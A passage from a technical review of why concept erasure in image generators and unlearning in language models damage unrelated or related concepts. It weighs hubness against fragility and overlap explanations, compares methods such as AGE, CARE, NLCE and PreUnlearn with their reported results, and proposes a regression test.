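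*PeriUn* (2026) offers indirect support for fragility, using a classifier. When researchers retrained the classifier without the forget set, the examples that the original model had recognized with low confidence changed most. But these examples were in the forget set, so the changes were not collateral damage.

On balance, fragility explains better than hubness why the same concepts are repeatedly suppressed, because their low scores before any removal have been measured, while the hubs are still hypothetical. After Saha and colleagues erased "large bed" from a model, it failed to draw a red clock, which may also have been a fragile concept.

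### What the replacement concept changes

Bui and colleagues also varied what the model should draw in place of the erased concept. For the main concept in each group, they tried a synonym, two related concepts, a general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. Synonyms caused the least damage but erased the target least effectively. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. General categories, such as "dog" for "English springer", still harmed related concepts. In all five groups, the best choice was a closely related concept that is not a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel".

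The formula for closed-form erasure may explain this. It moves the output for a concept y by s(y)·W(c\* − c₁), where c₁ is the target and c\* the replacement. The factor s(y) does not depend on the replacement, so changing the replacement affects how far and in what direction the outputs move, but not which concepts' outputs move most. For embeddings of length 1, the distance between target and replacement is 0.45 if their cosine similarity is 0.9 and 1 if it is 0.5. If W scales all directions equally, the more distant replacement moves the output for every other concept 2.2 times as far.

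A closely related replacement has another advantage. If it and the target are both spaniels, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, so the edit leaves those shared features intact for other spaniels. If the replacement is a synonym, the subtraction cancels nearly everything, including what the edit was supposed to remove.

Bui and colleagues fine-tuned their models, so the formula applies only by analogy, but their results fit it. Damage stayed local with every replacement and always affected "bell cote" and "oboe". Of the three parts of the split, the replacement seems to change mainly the effect of the removed concept and the pair effects among its relatives. The target's similarity to its neighbors does not depend on the replacement, so it alone cannot predict how much the neighbors are damaged.

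Their own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for a replacement during training. It solves

min over the new weights, max over c\* of: ‖ε′(c₁) − ε(c\*)‖² + λ‖ε′(c\*) − ε(c\*)‖²

where ε and ε′ are the outputs of the original and edited models, and λ sets the balance between the terms. Training the weights makes the target's output match the replacement's and keeps the replacement's own output unchanged. The search for c\* does the opposite and looks for the replacement with the largest total error. A synonym is a poor candidate because its output already matches the target's. A concept that the edit is disturbing is a good one, and since damage is local, it is probably a relative of the target. The replacement can be a weighted mixture of several concepts.

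The table shows the results of erasing five of the ten classes at once, averaged over four sets of five. AP is an earlier method by several of the same researchers.

| Method | Erased classes no longer recognized (%) | Other classes still recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100 | 49.5 |
| MACE | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| AP | 96.1 | 79.9 |
| AGE | 95.7 | 95.6 |

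AGE erased slightly less than UCE, MACE and AP but did almost no damage to the other classes. Its advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it preserved 83% of the images of other classes, compared with 75% for ESD. Its results also depend on the list of possible replacements. When the list came from ChatGPT and included near-synonyms such as "chapel" for "church", AGE preserved 96% of the images of other classes but removed only 42% of the target images.

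As a replacement for the target, AGE considers only the 100 concepts whose text embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target's. Hubs would be among those 100 for many targets. The second term in the objective protects the chosen replacement, so AGE might protect hubs more than other concepts. Bui and colleagues did not report whether AGE chose the same replacements for many targets, or whether it spared "bell cote" and "oboe".

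*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five types of replacement for ten targets, including "cat", "Eiffel Tower" and "knife". Replacements that overlapped with the target erased it least and did little damage to other concepts. Distant replacements did the most damage, both to concepts near the target and to a wider set. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept in the same category that lacks the target's defining features. This agrees with what Bui and colleagues found for close relatives, although they found little difference between unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

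Zhang and colleagues then built a method that automatically selects siblings as replacements and adds other siblings to the retain set. Across nine targets, the classifier still recognized the target in 46% of images with an empty prompt as the replacement, compared with 0.5% with their method. Accuracy on nearby concepts rose only from 91.4% to 92.5%. In this test, a better replacement mostly improved erasure, and the siblings added to the retain set may account for some of the gain in preservation.

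### Repeated forgetting in language models

The closest equivalent for language models comes from training them on new tasks. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) trained a separate copy of a model on each of up to 142 tasks. They measured how much worse each copy became at predicting thousands of texts from the original training data. For OLMo-7B, the measurements cover 85 tasks and about 140,000 texts.

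They approximated each matrix with a simple product,

damage(i, j) ≈ a(i) × b(j)

where a(i) depends only on the task and b(j) only on the text. Under this formula, every task harms the texts in the same proportions, and a harsher task merely harms them all more. It explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo models. Adding two more products of this kind, which lets different tasks harm different texts, raised the share to at least 69%.

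So the model does tend to get worse on the same texts whatever it learns. The product explains more than half of the variation, but part of that comes from differences between mild and harsh tasks rather than from the texts' vulnerability. The pattern was also weaker in newer models. In a comparison on 19 tasks, three products explained over 88% of the variation in Pythia and MPT, about 75% in OLMo-7B and about 65% in the more recent OLMo2.

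Similarity explained very little of the damage Jin and Ren measured in the smallest OLMo model. They compared the damage with shared words, similarity of internal representations and similarity of gradients, and every correlation was below 0.1 in size. By contrast, *What Should LLMs Forget* found that unlearning did more damage closer to the forget set. The results may differ because few general web documents closely resemble any one new task, whereas a retain set can include many facts closely related to the forgotten ones. Learning a task also differs from removing knowledge, so the examples that are repeatedly damaged need not be the same in both cases.

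These results fit hubness and fragility equally well. Jin and Ren did not count how many tasks had each text among their nearest neighbors.

### Highly connected facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied whether a fact's connections affect how well it survives unlearning. They made four language models forget either the Harry Potter books or US senators who served from 2000 to 2010. For each topic, they built a graph that links people, places and other entities mentioned together in the source text. A prompt's score is

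Σ f(n) × 0.85^h(n)

summed over the entities n that it mentions, where f(n) is how often an entity appears and h(n) is its number of links from the nearest prominent entity. A prompt scores higher if it names more entities or more central ones.

Before unlearning, the models recalled highly connected facts best, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between score and recall. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after training the models to give generic answers. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they became negative for both topics and all four models, from −0.14 to −0.25, meaning that better-connected facts were now less likely to be recalled. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

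This account resembles hubness because many separate removals damage the same fact. But the negative correlations are weak, explaining only 2–6% of the variation in recall, and other results in the same study count against the account. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent every model recalled more facts with them than with plain questions, by 5 to 17 points.

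Shah and colleagues also reworded prompts to change their scores without changing the question. After gradient ascent, raising low scores reduced recall from 13% to 4%, and lowering high scores increased it from 37% to 62%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but before rewording, the high-scoring prompts had higher recall than the low-scoring ones (37% versus 13%), which does not fit a negative correlation. Rewording also adds or removes hints, which may have changed recall instead of the score.

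The links in this graph record which entities appear together in a text, not which ones have similar vectors in a model, so connectedness here differs from k-occurrence. Links are also always mutual, and an entity can have any number of them, whereas nearest-neighbor lists have a fixed length and can be one-sided. Entities in the Harry Potter graph average about 55 links, and a main character can have hundreds. A character who shares chapters with almost everyone could still have a vector so distinctive that it appears in no other entity's nearest-neighbor list. Moreover, the facts in this study were supposed to disappear, so their loss was not collateral damage.

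### Losses on distant topics

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a language model could no longer answer after unlearning. They used RMU to unlearn a forget set about biology. To unlearn 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, they used three methods based on gradient ascent or a milder variant of it. Some of the test questions used keywords from the forget set in harmless ways, so instructions for mixing a bomb could lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. To find failures further from the forget set, they trained another language model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly.

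A third model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant the answer was nonsense or incomplete. The table shows the percentage of answers graded 1 after unlearning and the change in accuracy on MMLU, a general exam. Before unlearning, at most 1% of answers were graded 1.

| Method | Keyword questions | Searched questions | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | −2.3 |
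| GAKL | 75.2 | 89.4 | −1.9 |
| NPOGD | 31.7 | 82.3 | +0.1 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | −1.1 |

The results for keyword questions better indicate how much a model lost, because Ko and colleagues kept only the searched questions that had earned the highest reward, which the unlearned model had answered with gibberish. The high percentages for searched questions therefore show that such questions exist, but don't show how common they are.

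For the three gradient methods, the search found questions about cooking, folklore, entertainment and other topics far from drugs and weapons. One model answered a question about catching butterflies by repeating "1. P". For RMU, the questions stayed close to the forget set and were mostly about viruses and vaccines. Whether removal damages distant topics therefore depends on the method, the forget set or both, since the two changed together in these experiments. Folklore came up under all three gradient methods, as it would if the same concepts suffered each time, but this may be because the search started partly from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

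Some of these failures may come from wording. When asked how to wash one's hands, a model gave sensible advice about soap and sanitizer, then got stuck repeating "here's". It could still produce the relevant information but could not continue after a common phrase, which fits the cue explanation better than hubness. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar failures in models that also process images. Its test questions focus on generic text patterns in the forget set's responses.

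Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by adding 600 of the questions their search had found to the retain set and unlearning again. The average grade on those questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. A new search then found other questions, and 87% of the answers to them received a grade of 1. If a small, fixed group of concepts took most of the damage, protecting it should have made new failures harder to find. The new failures are only weak evidence against such a group, because the repair barely worked and the search is designed to find whatever failures remain.

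The damage also varied greatly between runs. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times while updating all the model's weights, the average grade on keyword questions was 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. So the model may answer a question badly after one run but well after another with the same forget set. Ko and colleagues used only one forget set for each method, so their experiments cannot show whether the model would fail the same questions whatever it had to forget.

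## Whether correcting the geometry reduces the damage

If hubs cause the damage to related concepts, removing hubness from the embeddings should reduce it. If the cause is overlap between particular concepts, an edit should do less damage when it preserves what the target shares with related concepts. Researchers have tried hubness corrections mainly on search and classification, while most methods that protect related concepts during concept removal address overlap.

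### Standard corrections for hubness

The simplest correction subtracts the mean μ of all the embeddings from each one:

x' = x − μ

As in the earlier worked example, this removes the direction that the embeddings share.

Local scaling adjusts each similarity for how close the two points are to their other neighbors. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* uses a version called CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling):

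CSLS(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbors, and r(y) is the same average for y. A hub is close to many points, so its r is high, which lowers all its scores.

Mutual proximity asks whether two points are close from both sides. In its simplest form, it is

MP(x, y) = P(cos(x, z) < cos(x, y)) × P(cos(y, z) < cos(x, y))

where z is a random other point. The first factor is the share of points less similar to x than y is, and the second is the share less similar to y than x is.

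Suppose "cat" has a cosine of 0.60 with a hub and 0.55 with "lynx", and r is 0.55 for "cat", 0.65 for the hub and 0.50 for "lynx". The hub is closer to "cat" than 99% of other concepts are, and "lynx" is closer than 98% are. But "cat" is closer to the hub than only 50% of other concepts are, compared with 97% for "lynx".

| Neighbor of "cat" | Cosine | CSLS | Mutual proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
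| Lynx | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Both corrections make "lynx" the nearest neighbor. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) lists mutual proximity and local scaling among the most successful corrections in an earlier comparison. These two methods change only the scores, whereas subtracting the mean changes the embeddings.

### Sentence embeddings

In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) tested hubness corrections on Sentence-BERT models, which represent each text by one embedding. They classified each text by the labels of its nearest neighbors, so the error rate shows how often those neighbors give the wrong label.

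Their best correction combined mutual proximity with a step called f-norm. In each dimension, f-norm replaces the embeddings' values with random draws from a normal distribution, keeping the values' original rank order. It then scales every embedding to unit length. The idea comes from Gaussian data, where scaling to unit length lowered the skewness of 10-occurrences from 11.62 to 0.37 in their highest-dimensional example.

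On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, the combined correction lowered one model's skewness by 75%, from 7.58 to 1.89. The error rate fell from 31.8% to 28.9%, a relative drop of about 9%. Three other models gave similar results. On two other data sets, where skewness started at only about 2, the error rate barely changed.

Even where hubness was strong, removing three-quarters of it eliminated only about one error in eleven. Some of that improvement may not come from reducing hubness, since Nielsen and Hansen note that f-norm also weakens the few coordinates that can dominate cosine similarity.

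Mutual proximity alone raised the skewness on 20 Newsgroups because it left the largest hubs, which were posts with no text, in place. Ten of these posts appeared in more than 100 neighbor lists both before and after this correction. After the combined correction, every empty post appeared in 4 to 17 lists.

### A correction that creates hubs

Changing the embeddings can also make hubness worse. For example, some researchers close CLIP's modality gap, the separation between its image and text embeddings, by shifting the two clusters toward each other. If g is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding, each image x becomes x − αg and each text t becomes t + αg. At α = 0.5, the two means are equal.

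*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* examines how this shift affects CLIP when it classifies an image by choosing the class name with the most similar embedding. Before rescaling to unit length, the shift changes the score of class c by −α(g·t_c), plus terms that are the same for every class. If g·t_c is −0.40 for one class and −0.36 for another, then at α = 0.5 the first class's score rises by 0.02 relative to the second's for every image. Classes with the largest gains become "prediction hubs", which CLIP chooses for far too many images.

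Across ten data sets, the shift at α = 0.5 lowered accuracy by an average of 15.1 points. The predicted gain had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images assigned to each class. Using CSLS instead of cosine similarity reduced the drop to 7.4 points, but accuracy still fell as predictions became more concentrated.

Subtracting each cluster's own mean worked better. Accuracy varied by an average of only 0.2 points across all values of α, compared with 18.5 points without the subtraction. But the subtraction also changed the unshifted model's accuracy, by between −4.2 and +4.1 points depending on the data set. CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap through further training, barely changed the concentration of predictions. Whether a correction removes hubs therefore depends on how it moves individual embeddings, not just on whether it narrows the average gap.

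### CARE

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* points out that earlier methods for protecting neighbors do not model how much they overlap with the target. CARE, the method that Upman and colleagues propose, does take this overlap into account. It keeps AdaVD's subtraction from each value vector v, but replaces the target's value vector t with a direction d:

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

v' = v − δ × (d·v)/(d·d) × d

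The rows of B are the value vectors of M concepts to keep, called anchors. I is the identity matrix, and δ is AdaVD's gate. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that point in directions common among the anchors, so the edit mostly removes what is specific to the target.

The shrinkage parameter γ controls how strongly this happens. Suppose the target is (0.8, 0.6) and the only anchor is a generic cartoon, (1, 0). The first coordinate represents cartoon features, and the second represents features specific to Snoopy. With the gate fully open, the losses in squared length are as follows.

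| γ | Loss to the cartoon | Loss to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (same as AdaVD) | 64% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 48% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 36% |

Upman and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small γ, the edit leaves any linear combination of anchor vectors unchanged. But in this limit, the target also keeps everything it shares with the anchors.

The tests of CARE used Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the target's CLIP score, which measures how well the images still match the target's name, and the FID of one kept concept. Lower is better for both.

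| Erased concept | Target score, AdaVD | Target score, CARE | Kept concept | FID, AdaVD | FID, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 20.28 | 19.42 | Mickey Mouse | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| Van Gogh | 24.87 | 23.63 | Caravaggio | 6.84 | 4.80 |
| Bruce Lee | 20.67 | 18.42 | Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 |
| Melania Trump | 23.28 | 21.90 | Anne Hathaway | 6.52 | 6.85 |

CARE usually erased the target more thoroughly than AdaVD and changed kept concepts less. AdaVD had already avoided most of the damage seen with MACE, under which Mickey Mouse's FID was 118. Erasing several related targets together was harder. In a test that erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse at once, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD. Mickey's score was 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD, where lower is better.

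Two of SpongeBob's scores are hard to reconcile, which casts some doubt on the preservation results. After CARE erased Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, about as low as Mickey's when Mickey was an erasure target. But SpongeBob's FID was only 7.42, which means the images had hardly changed. The low CLIP score may be an error, because SpongeBob scored 27.24 after the joint erasure of Snoopy and Mickey.

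The tests of γ also suggest that the generator loses a concept abruptly once the edit removes enough of it. When the target was Bruce Lee, the score was 30.0 at γ = 0.1, almost the same as without any edit, but 17.2 at γ = 0.2. Melania Trump's score also fell, from 29.4 to 21.6. Both drops are steep even though the direction d changes smoothly with γ. The hubness explanation depends on such a threshold, but these two cases show one only for targets, not for the concepts that developers want to keep.

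The choice of anchors also mattered. Anchors closely related to Bruce Lee raised his score from 17.2 to 22.9, because protecting them also protected part of the Bruce Lee concept. Cats reappeared in Amara and colleagues' experiment for the same reason. But this overlap does not explain why related anchors also gave a worse FID for Tom Cruise (9.98 instead of 6.53).

CARE's success does not show whether hubs were involved, because CARE would work equally well on the hub and on ordinary concepts, and it does not require counting neighbors. In the earlier worked example, with six ordinary concepts as anchors (CARE's usual number) and γ close to 0, the loss of squared length falls from 50% to 1.8% for the hub and from 25% to 0.9% for other ordinary concepts, a factor of 28 in both cases.

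Other methods follow the same principle. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) looks for a direction specific to the unwanted class, compared with the classes to keep, at each stage of an image classifier. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) moves the target away from its original meaning while preserving at least 80% of its similarity to a generic concept.

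### NLCE

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose a method, NLCE, that protects neighbors explicitly. It has three stages:

1. It weakens the target's directions in the cross-attention layers and restores the part that neighbors share.
2. It finds the regions of the image where the target still has an effect and reduces attention to the target there.
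3. It sets the image features in the most affected regions to zero.

The first stage multiplies the key and value matrices by

P = I − aP_T + bP_N P_T

where P_T and P_N are weighted projections onto the target's and neighbors' directions, and a and b are between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one neighbor, its cosine with the target is 0.8, and a, b and the projection weights are all 1. Without the last term, the neighbor would keep only 36% of its component along its own original direction. With it, the neighbor keeps all of that component, though the edit still adds a smaller component in another direction. The target's vector becomes 0.8 times the neighbor's, so a prompt for the target would tend to produce the neighbor.

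Shi and colleagues tested NLCE on flowers and dog breeds, whose classes look similar. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier still recognized. The results for a single class are averages over two flowers and two breeds. GLoCE is an earlier method that also limits its edits to part of the image.

| Method | Single class: target | Single class: others | Ten breeds: targets | Ten breeds: others |
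|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9 | 56 | 4 | 10 |
| RECE | 0 | 67 | 2 | 20 |
| AdaVD | 15 | 66 | 34 | 60 |
| GLoCE | 59 | 76 | 78 | 78 |
| NLCE | 7 | 80 | 27 | 92 |

NLCE preserved the other classes best in both tests. Surprisingly, it preserved them better after erasing ten breeds than after erasing one. This is probably because, with several targets, NLCE applies a target's edit only if the prompt names that target or has an embedding similar to it. Many prompts for other breeds may therefore have run on an unedited model, so the result may be partly due to filtering prompts as well as to changing the geometry. Shi and colleagues also tested the method with and without its later stages, but every version included the neighbor term, so the comparison does not show how much that term contributes.

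Hubs could affect which neighbors NLCE chooses. NLCE first searches a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, for the concepts whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target. It then drops abstract and obscure concepts and ranks the rest by visual similarity. Like retain lists built from nearest neighbors, this method might protect hubs most.

### When removal can be clean

*ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which removing a concept does little harm. Its method makes CLIP's image encoder forget a concept. It subtracts the mean image embedding from each image embedding and the mean text embedding from each concept's text embedding, then writes each image as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, a picture of an airplane might be 0.6 "airplane" plus 0.3 "sky" plus a small remainder.

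The selectivity theorem bounds the effect of removing the target concepts' terms, whose weights total W, from this sum. The image's similarity to a text query for the target falls by at least αW, where α is the lowest similarity between that query and any removed concept. Its similarity to an unrelated query changes by at most ηW, where η is the largest absolute similarity between the unrelated query and any removed concept.

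If W = 0.6, α = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the target's score falls by at least 0.48 and the other score changes by at most 0.06. With η = 0.5, the other score could change by 0.30. Removal affects the target much more than the other concept when η is much smaller than α, which depends on how much those particular concepts overlap. A hub matters here only because its η is high for many targets.

The theorem assumes that the target's terms are exactly zero, but in practice Lin and colleagues fine-tune the encoder. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they lowered accuracy on airplanes from 54.1% to 1.2%, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 66.6% to 74.6%. Most of this preservation came from training beyond the forgetting loss, which on its own lowered accuracy on the other classes to 40.5%. Adding a loss that protects the rest of each airplane picture raised it to 55.9%,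 and adding training on the retained classes raised it to 74.6%.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives another reason why exact protection fails in practice. Its edit is perpendicular to the embeddings of the kept concepts, but those concepts still change slightly because the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. "Church" in a full sentence therefore has a somewhat different embedding from the one the edit protects.

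### Correcting a score or a representation

All these methods reduce the overlap between what the edit removes and what the kept concepts need. Their success supports the similarity and overlap explanations, but it is not evidence against hubness, because they would also protect a hub. The same is true of Local Teacher Distillation, AGE and GOAL, which change the training labels, the replacement concept and the gradients, respectively.

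Testing whether hubness causes the damage would require correcting the vectors that the edit acts on, for example by subtracting the mean from the value vectors before projecting out the target. Replacing cosine similarity with CSLS leaves the model and the edit unchanged, so it can help predict which concepts will be damaged but cannot reduce the damage, unless the method uses the scores to decide what to protect, as NLCE does when it selects neighbors.

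If the damage comes from a shared direction, subtracting the mean should reduce it most for hubs, but also for concepts unrelated to the target. It should help close relatives much less, because what "cat" shares with "lynx" is mostly absent from the average of all concepts. If the damage to relatives stays the same, their similarity to the target is the better explanation for most of the known damage.

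No published study appears to have applied a hubness correction to concept removal or refusal training and measured its effect on the damage. *ICED* comes closest, since it subtracts the mean before removing a concept, but Lin and colleagues did not test the method without that step. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* tests both a corrected score and corrected embeddings, but only for classification. In classification, the score alone decides the result, so correcting the score can help directly.

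### Refusal directions

Subtracting the mean has been used for longer in steering, which changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) computes this vector by averaging activations over texts with the desired property and subtracting the average over a general set of texts, an idea inspired by anisotropy. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), mean-centring lowered toxicity more than earlier steering methods.

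The same correction cannot improve the refusal direction, which is already a difference between two averages, as in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). If the averages a (for prompts the model should refuse) and b (for harmless ones) contain the same offset μ, then

(a − μ) − (b − μ) = a − b

and the offset cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out for steering vectors in general. If a shared direction still causes over-refusal, it must be one that is stronger in harmful prompts than in harmless ones.

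Other changes to a steering vector can still affect over-refusal. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes high-curvature ("sharp") directions from vectors that make a model refuse. These directions held about 1% of the vector's energy in one model and 2.6% in another. Removing them strengthened refusal of unsafe prompts, with the same or less over-refusal on 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. Steering with the sharp directions alone made both models refuse 95–97% of those harmless prompts. A small part of a vector can therefore cause much of the over-refusal. However, the experiment selected that part by curvature and did not measure whether it was shared among prompts or made any of them hubs.

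## How well damage can be forecast, and how hubness could be tested

If developers knew in advance which concepts a removal would harm, they could protect those concepts or choose a narrower target. The entanglement coefficient κ roughly indicates in advance how much harm a removal may do. In *PreUnlearn*, Su and colleagues forecast the damage to particular sets of text before any unlearning.

### The PreUnlearn experiments

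Su and colleagues built their 100 forget sets by turning Wikipedia passages into embeddings with a small separate model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and grouping them into ten topics. They unlearned each set separately on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three algorithms: gradient ascent; NPO, a milder variant of gradient ascent; and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

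Average damage decreased with distance in all six combinations. For Llama under gradient ascent, for example, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set and 2.42 times on other topics. Unlearning some topics did more harm to other topics, and some topics were more vulnerable whichever topic the model unlearned.

Forecasting damage is useful only if forget sets differ in how much harm they do. Su and colleagues say that the most and least damaging sets differ by a factor of 2.15. But they give the same figure for the decay with distance, where it matches 5.20 divided by 2.42. One of the two may be a copying error.

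The quantity they forecast is

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A ρ of 0 means no damage to the evaluation set, and 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The averages for Llama under gradient ascent correspond to a ρ of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. The damage to question accuracy was only 39% and 31% of that on the forget set, so ρ may overstate how many answers a model loses. ρ is also sensitive to noise when unlearning is mild. If perplexity on the forget set rises by only 5%, a 1% change on the evaluation set moves ρ by 0.2.

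### Forecasts on new topics

The forecasts use 80 features that describe the forget set, the evaluation set and the relation between them, such as the distance between their average embeddings (centroids). Su and colleagues trained a linear model and two models based on decision trees. They tested the models on each of nine topics in turn, training on the other eight, and then on a tenth topic that they had kept out of training.

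The table gives R², the share of the variation in ρ that the forecast explains. Each row uses the method that did best on the nine topics, because a developer would have to choose a method before seeing the results for a new topic.

| Model | Algorithm | Nine topics, each left out in turn | Tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
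| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The forecasts explained about half or more of the variation in every case. But the last column covers a single topic with ten forget sets, and the choice of method greatly affected the result there. For Qwen under gradient ascent, the linear model would have explained 75% of the variation on the tenth topic, while one of the tree methods would have explained only 26%.

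The nine-topic test may also be easier than it looks. It keeps forget sets on the tested topic out of training, but all forget sets share the same pool of evaluation texts. If the training data pairs an evaluation set with other forget sets, a forecasting model could learn that the evaluation set is easily damaged without learning how damage depends on distance from the forget set.

### Distance alone and the conflicting correlations

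Su and colleagues also tested forecasts for Llama that used only the centroids. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual damage when they left out one topic at a time.

| Algorithm | Centroids only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The distance between two sets of text therefore carries much of the information, and for UNDIAL the other features add nothing.

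Elsewhere, Su and colleagues report much higher rank correlations for the same kind of split, up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models. They do not explain the difference. The 0.93 might belong to Qwen, but the UNDIAL range includes Llama, for which the table gives 0.59. The R² of 0.82 for Llama under gradient ascent implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90, which fits the higher figure better. But an ordinary correlation can be high while a rank correlation is low if a few extreme pairs cause most of the variation. The lower figures might also come from ranking pairs within smaller groups. The comparison between centroids and all features is probably still sound, but it is uncertain how well the forecasts rank damage.

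### What the weights say about hubness

In the linear model, centroid distance has the clearest effect, with a weight of −0.077, so the model predicts less damage when sets are farther apart. The average similarity of evaluation passages to their nearest neighbors has a small negative weight, −0.022. This feature measures how tightly packed an evaluation set is, not how many forget sets have it as a neighbor. Its negative weight is therefore not direct evidence against hubness, although a hub might be expected to have close neighbors and more damage, which would make the weight positive.

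Individual weights are also hard to interpret because many of the features overlap. For example, variation in passage length within the forget set has a weight of +0.044 when measured in characters and −0.050 when measured in words, though the two features capture almost the same thing.

*PreUnlearn* could not have detected much hubness. It averaged over 50 passages, which hides any single hub, and discarded passages outside dense clusters, which probably removed many antihubs. Its embeddings also came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rather than from the edited models. Hubs often do not carry over from one model to another, even though topics that are close in one are usually close in the other.

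*UPCORE* (2025) identifies a different warning sign, high variance in the model's internal states across the forget set. Removing outliers from the forget set lowered this variance and reduced the damage to other knowledge. By contrast, Su and colleagues found more damage from forget sets whose passages were more alike. The two results may be compatible, because *UPCORE* measured variance inside the edited model, while Su and colleagues used separate embeddings and divided damage by the amount of forgetting.

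### Forecasts from earlier damage

A forecast can also be based only on the damage seen in earlier runs, without considering what the texts are about. Jin and Ren did this for models that forget while learning new tasks. After training on a new task, they measured the damage to 30 texts and used the pattern from earlier tasks to predict the damage to the rest. This is not strictly a forecast made before training, but a variant that measured the 30 texts a tenth of the way through training also helped.

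The table gives F1 scores for predicting which examples a version of OLMo-7B would get wrong after training. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method finds more of the forgotten examples and raises fewer false alarms. Random guessing scored 6.4.

| Forecast | Similar new tasks | Different new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task effect plus example effect | 55.8 | 43.6 |
| Matrix factorization | 58.2 | 42.9 |
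| Text embeddings | 55.5 | 43.0 |

The first method assumes that each task has a severity and each example a vulnerability, with no specific relation between a particular task and a particular example. It forecast forgetting as well as embeddings of the texts did. Jin and Ren then used their forecasts to choose which old examples to repeat during training. This reduced forgetting more than choosing at random, while choosing examples by the similarity of their gradients did no better than random.

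A test of hubness should therefore check whether k-occurrence predicts damage better than a concept's record under other removals does. If it doesn't, k-occurrence may still help explain that record, but developers would gain little from computing it.

### Why 25 concepts are too few

The 25-concept matrix of Bui and colleagues cannot show a skewed distribution of k-occurrences. With k = 10, the average k-occurrence is 10 and the highest possible is 24, while Nielsen and colleagues count a point as a hub only if its k-occurrence is at least 100 for the same k. A smaller k would not help much because the concepts come in groups of five. With k = 4, most would probably have the other four members of their group as neighbors, so each would appear in about four neighbor lists.

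The same limit appears in real data. One data set that Radovanović and colleagues included had 10,000 coordinates but only 100 points, and its estimated intrinsic dimension was about 23. Its skewness was 0.63, compared with 2.06 for 10,000 Gaussian points in 20 dimensions.

Researchers could count neighbors over a larger vocabulary and then look up the 25 concepts, but the sample would still be too small. If the top 1% of concepts are hubs, there is a 78% chance that 25 random concepts include none. With only 25 concepts, a standard test would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between k-occurrence and damage only if the true correlation were about 0.53 or higher.

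### A regression test

A test of the hubness explanation on an image generator could have four steps:

1. Choose about 5,000 concepts that the original model can draw, and count how many of the others have each one among their ten nearest neighbors.
2. Select 1,000 of them to measure, with enough hubs and antihubs for a comparison.
3. Remove 100 randomly chosen targets, one at a time, each from a fresh copy of the model.
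4. After each removal, generate images of the 1,000 concepts and measure the damage D(i, j) to concept j from removing target i.

The researchers would then fit

D(i, j) = r(i) + f(cos(i, j)) + β·log(1 + N(j)) + γ₁F(j) + γ₂A(j) + γ₃S(j) + error
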